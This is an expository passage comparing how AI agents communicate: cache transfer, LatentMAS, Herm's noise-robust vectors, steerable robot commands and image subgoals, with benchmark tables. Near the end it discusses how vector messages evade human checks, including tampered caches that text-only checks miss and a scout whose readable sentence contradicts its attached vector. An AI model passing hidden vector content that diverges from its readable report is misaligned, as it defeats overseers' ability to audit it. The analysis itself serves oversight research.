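Here $S$ is the size of the payload and $B$ is the bandwidth, so $S/B$ is the sending time. $T$ is the time saved by not writing and reading text, and $c$ is the time spent setting up the transfer, translating the vectors and inserting them. Suppose a cache takes up 150 megabytes, at 150 kilobytes per token for 1,000 tokens. It replaces a 200-token message that would take 2 seconds to write. Inside a computer that moves 50 gigabytes per second, the transfer takes 3 milliseconds, far less than the time needed to write the message. Between two robots on a 100-megabit wireless link, it takes 12 seconds. Liu reports that one method compresses caches by a factor of five or six, but the transfer would still take at least 2 seconds. The text itself would be about a kilobyte.

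### LatentMAS and its baselines

*Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) presents LatentMAS, a system in which only the last agent writes text. Each earlier agent feeds its final hidden state back in as its next input, up to 80 times, instead of choosing a word. A fixed matrix, calculated from the model's embeddings, first converts the hidden state into the kind of vector the model normally takes as input. The agent then passes its whole cache to the next agent. The method requires no training.

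In one version, a planner, a critic, a refiner and a solver work in a chain. In another, specialists in maths, science and code report to a summariser. Zou and colleagues tested both versions on nine benchmarks covering maths, science, medicine, common sense and programming, and compared them with a single model and with the same teams exchanging text. The table shows the chain's accuracy and running time on four of these benchmarks, using the Qwen3-14B model.

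| Benchmark | Single model | Team using text | LatentMAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths (GSM8K) | 83.7%, 536 s | 93.8%, 3,729 s | 95.2%, 1,952 s |
| Medical questions (MedQA) | 64.7%, 1,360 s | 80.3%, 4,142 s | 80.7%, 1,420 s |
| Harder science questions (ARC-Challenge) | 92.6%, 338 s | 95.9%, 5,125 s | 95.6%, 1,136 s |
| Programming (HumanEval+) | 76.8%, 1,084 s | 81.1%, 4,062 s | 86.5%, 1,285 s |

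The LatentMAS paper's headline figure of up to 14.6% higher accuracy is the chain's average gain over a single model. The gain over teams that communicate in text is 2.8% for the chain and 4.6% for the team of specialists. These seem to be relative gains. In percentage points, the chain's 24 published results with Qwen models average about 8 points above the single model and only 1.5 above the text team. So most of the improvement comes from having a team, and the main benefit of dropping text is speed, with LatentMAS running about four times as fast as the text teams.

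Even the speed comparison leaves out an obvious alternative, a text team limited to short messages. A latent agent stops after at most 80 internal steps, while the text agents could write thousands of tokens. Limiting message length would make the text team faster too, and might lose little accuracy. *When Less Latent Leads to Better Relay* (2026) mentions an earlier system, Optima, that trains agents to shorten their messages, so the comparison would be feasible.

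For RL agents, the bigger limitation is that every LatentMAS agent receives the same question, so no agent has an observation that the others lack. The experiments show that a model can continue a copy's reasoning from its cache, but they don't show that a cache is a good way to report a private observation. The cache also grows along the chain. *Task-Oriented Key-Layer KV Communication for Efficient Latent Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) studies a four-agent setting in which each agent passes on everything it inherited plus its own additions.

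### Numbers that survive noise

Herm, the StarCraft system that turns vectors into template sentences, uses message vectors whose structure Song and colleagues chose in advance, partly for unreliable channels. In ordinary binary code, 3 is 011 and 7 is 111, so an error in the first digit turns a 3 into a 7. Herm instead assigns two unrelated random vectors to the lowest and highest values of an attribute. For a value 40% of the way up, it takes the first 40% of the numbers from the high vector and the rest from the low one. If each vector has ten numbers, the vectors for 40% and 50% differ in only one place, so noise is more likely to confuse neighbouring values than distant ones.

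Song and colleagues added random noise to the messages in a food-gathering game. On an 11-by-11 map, the score of Herm, which uses structured vectors, fell from 96.1 to 81.8 at the highest noise level. A version with a learned neural encoder fell from 74.3 to 60.3. Both lost about 14 points, as they did on a smaller map. In this game, the team scored higher with structured vectors at every noise level but was no less sensitive to noise.

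Another test better supports the claim of robustness. Song and colleagues took MAIC, whose agents send each other numerical recommendations for actions, and converted its messages to Herm's format, with 1,024 numbers per message. Under heavy noise, success rose from 20% to 100% in a simple corridor game and from 16.6% to 34.6% on a StarCraft map. Without noise, success on the StarCraft map fell from 78.8% to 70.6% because the conversion lost some precision. Deliberate interference is harder to resist. On the same map, an attack that altered messages to change the receivers' actions cut Herm's own success rate from 79.0% to 25.1%.

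Herm's vectors can also connect a trained team to a language-model teammate. With DeepSeek-V3.2, the best of the three models tried, the team scored between 10.6 and 22.5 points less than the full RL team, depending on the map. The language model reads sentences translated from the vectors but doesn't write any to its teammates. They receive an automatic encoding of what it sees and has recently done, so it can't tell them "wait for me behind the cliff". Song and colleagues added the language model only after training because of the cost of running it in real time.

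### When "grasp the screw" is too coarse

Even when a robot's planner has plenty of time to write a sentence, the controller may not be able to use it. Chen, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control*, give the example of a robot that has to put a screw on a plate. The planner writes "Grasp the screw", and the robot picks up a toy corn cob. The planner tells it to release the corn and repeats the command, but the robot picks up the corn again, then a mushroom twice. The planner identifies each mistake, but the controller doesn't recognise the screw, and the planner has no other way to indicate it in a subtask sentence.

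Chen and colleagues trained controllers to accept several kinds of command:

- whole tasks and subtasks, such as "reach for the carrot";
- simple motions, such as "move left";
- points in the camera image, as in "pick up the object at [x, y]";
- paths for the gripper, given as a list of points;
- combinations of these.

Other models labelled existing robot recordings with such commands, expanding 38,000 task descriptions into nearly two million commands. The controllers learned by imitation rather than from reward.

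In one experiment, a person took the planner's place and could change the command at most once every two seconds. The robot succeeded almost every time when the person could use every kind of command. When the person could use only one kind, the best choice depended on the task. Points and paths worked best for unfamiliar objects, and motions for tasks that depended on where things were. Task and subtask commands were never the best choice, though they were reliable for familiar steps such as reaching for a known object.

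With Gemini 3.0 as the planner, the full range of commands also beat subtasks alone on tasks with several steps. The planner could see its earlier commands and their results, so it could switch from a point to a motion when the point failed, though it didn't always choose the right alternative. The method needs varied recordings, and Chen and colleagues say it can't easily be applied to LIBERO, whose demonstrations are too uniform.

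These commands are all text, so they can include numbers where words alone would be vague. A point in a 200-by-200 image specifies one of 40,000 positions, or about 15 bits of information, and a person can check it by marking it on the image. "Move left" is less exact than it sounds. The controller tended to respond by moving left and down towards something it could grasp, which often helped, but the command became ambiguous when there were two objects on the left.

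### Showing the controller a picture

The planner can also send images of what the scene should look like next. An image can specify positions that would be tedious to describe in words, but the planner may generate a scene that the controller can't bring about. *Online Self-Training for Co-Adaptation in Hierarchical Diffusion Policies* (Grislain, Kappel and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem with ORCHID, a system that attempts many tasks, keeps the successful attempts, and trains both the planner and the controller to imitate them. ORCHID falls between reinforcement learning and imitation learning because it selects examples by success but learns from them by imitation.

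On CALVIN, a simulated tabletop benchmark, the robot has to complete up to five instructions in a row. It completed an average of 2.69 before this process, 4.28 after three rounds, and 4.52 after a fourth, longer round. FLOWER, a pretrained model about twice as large, averaged 4.35, but it did not practise in the environment, which gave ORCHID an advantage.

Grislain and colleagues then retrained each half separately, with the amount of data held constant.

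| Retrained on successful attempts | Instructions completed in a row |
|---|---|
| Neither | 2.69 |
| Planner only | 2.45 |
| Controller only | 2.86 |
| Both | 2.89 |

Retraining only the planner made its images easier to reach but lowered success. An image doesn't specify every detail that matters, such as the angle from which the gripper should approach. The controller had learned from human demonstrations how to fill in those details, and the new planner's images required different ones.

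The retrained controller also became slightly worse at following images from human demonstrations, with success falling from 90.0% to 87.6%. As with language drift, the planner and controller came to work better with each other but less well with outsiders. After three rounds, the controller's success rate recovered to 91.2% with the human images, compared with 92.1% with its own planner's images. Grislain and colleagues did not train a version with written subgoals, so their results don't show whether images work better than sentences.

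### Factories, and where the boundary lies

In their review, Bahrpeyma and Reichelt propose that factories use language models to interpret instructions, draft rewards, talk to people and do the slower planning. Policies trained with MARL would handle the frequent decisions that machines make from local information, and a separate layer would check that their actions are safe. They argue that a numeric policy's deliberation is done in advance, during training, while a language model has to deliberate when each decision is needed. They add that numeric policies don't come with broad knowledge or a way of talking to staff, and may need retraining when the factory changes.

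In their review, Bahrpeyma and Reichelt found no evidence yet that controllers made only of language models can match trained policies where timing is strict and mistakes are dangerous, but they note that this doesn't make it impossible. They took multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) as their starting point, searched no fixed set of databases and rated the evidence themselves, without independent coders. They also note that MARL's good fit with the problem doesn't guarantee speed or safety in a particular factory.

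Delay rules out fewer uses of language than their division suggests. They say a breakdown calls for a decision within seconds, so a 0.2-second message is easily fast enough, and 2 seconds of reasoning may be too. Reliability is probably a bigger obstacle than speed for rescheduling after a breakdown.

Bahrpeyma and Reichelt suggest that faster local models, restricted output formats and language-model teams trained with MARL could move the boundary further. The definition of a Dec-POMDP doesn't require the policy to be a small numeric network. In robotics, the boundary has already moved. One of Chen and colleagues' controllers is a language model with 7 billion parameters that writes each movement as seven tokens, one for each dimension of the action. At 100 tokens per second, that takes 70 milliseconds, and at 140 it would fit into a 50-millisecond step. The controller is fast enough partly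 because it writes movement codes instead of sentences.

A fair test would give both kinds of policy the same observations, hardware and deadlines. It would measure accuracy as well as speed, because a faster model can still send a false report.

### Matching the channel to the task

The table compares the channels, using the example sizes above and GLC's 32-bit symbols.

| Channel | Delay | Size | Use with a new partner | What a person can read |
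|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence | Grows with each token | Up to 330 bits for 20 tokens | Works if the partner knows the language | The message |
| Learned symbol or vector | Usually within a step | 32 to 8,192 bits | Needs shared training or a translator | At best a translation |
| Language model's cache | Depends on the link | 150 megabytes | Needs the same model or a translator | Nothing without a decoder |
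| Point in an image | A few tokens | 15 bits | Needs the same camera view | A spot on the image |
| Image of a subgoal | Time to generate the image | 120 kilobytes uncompressed | Needs a controller trained on images | The intended scene |

Numbers suit messages that agents need at every step and that always contain the same few quantities, such as the positions of ten Banelings that have to strike together. The agents can learn the code, or an LLM can design it in advance, as in LMAC. Sentences suit messages that are rare, stay true for a while and might be about anything, such as a collapsed cliff or a supervisor's change of plan. They are also the safest choice for a partner the agents haven't met. If the partner is a person whose warnings fall into a few known types, a small semantic encoder can turn the sentences into numbers for a fast policy. Points suit objects that the controller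 can see but can't name, and images suit arrangements of objects. Caches make most sense when copies of one model work through a long text on the same computer.

Replacing text with vectors makes mistakes harder to find. If a scout writes "cellar" and the target is in the kitchen, anyone who checks can see the error. If the scout sends a vector, a supervisor needs a decoder and then has to work out whether the scout or the decoder was wrong. Zou and colleagues built a "debug mode" that turns LatentMAS's internal steps into text, but a readable translation may leave out something the next agent uses.

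Liu suggests sending both a short statement for people and a vector for the details. Liu cites evidence that checks on the text alone can miss tampering with a cache. Cryptography can show that nobody changed the vector on the way, but not that the vector agrees with the text. A scout could write "The target is in the cellar" and attach a vector that sends the hunter to the kitchen. A designer would have to keep the sentence and swap the vector to find out which one the hunter follows. If the hunter changes direction, the readable log doesn't explain the hunter's move.
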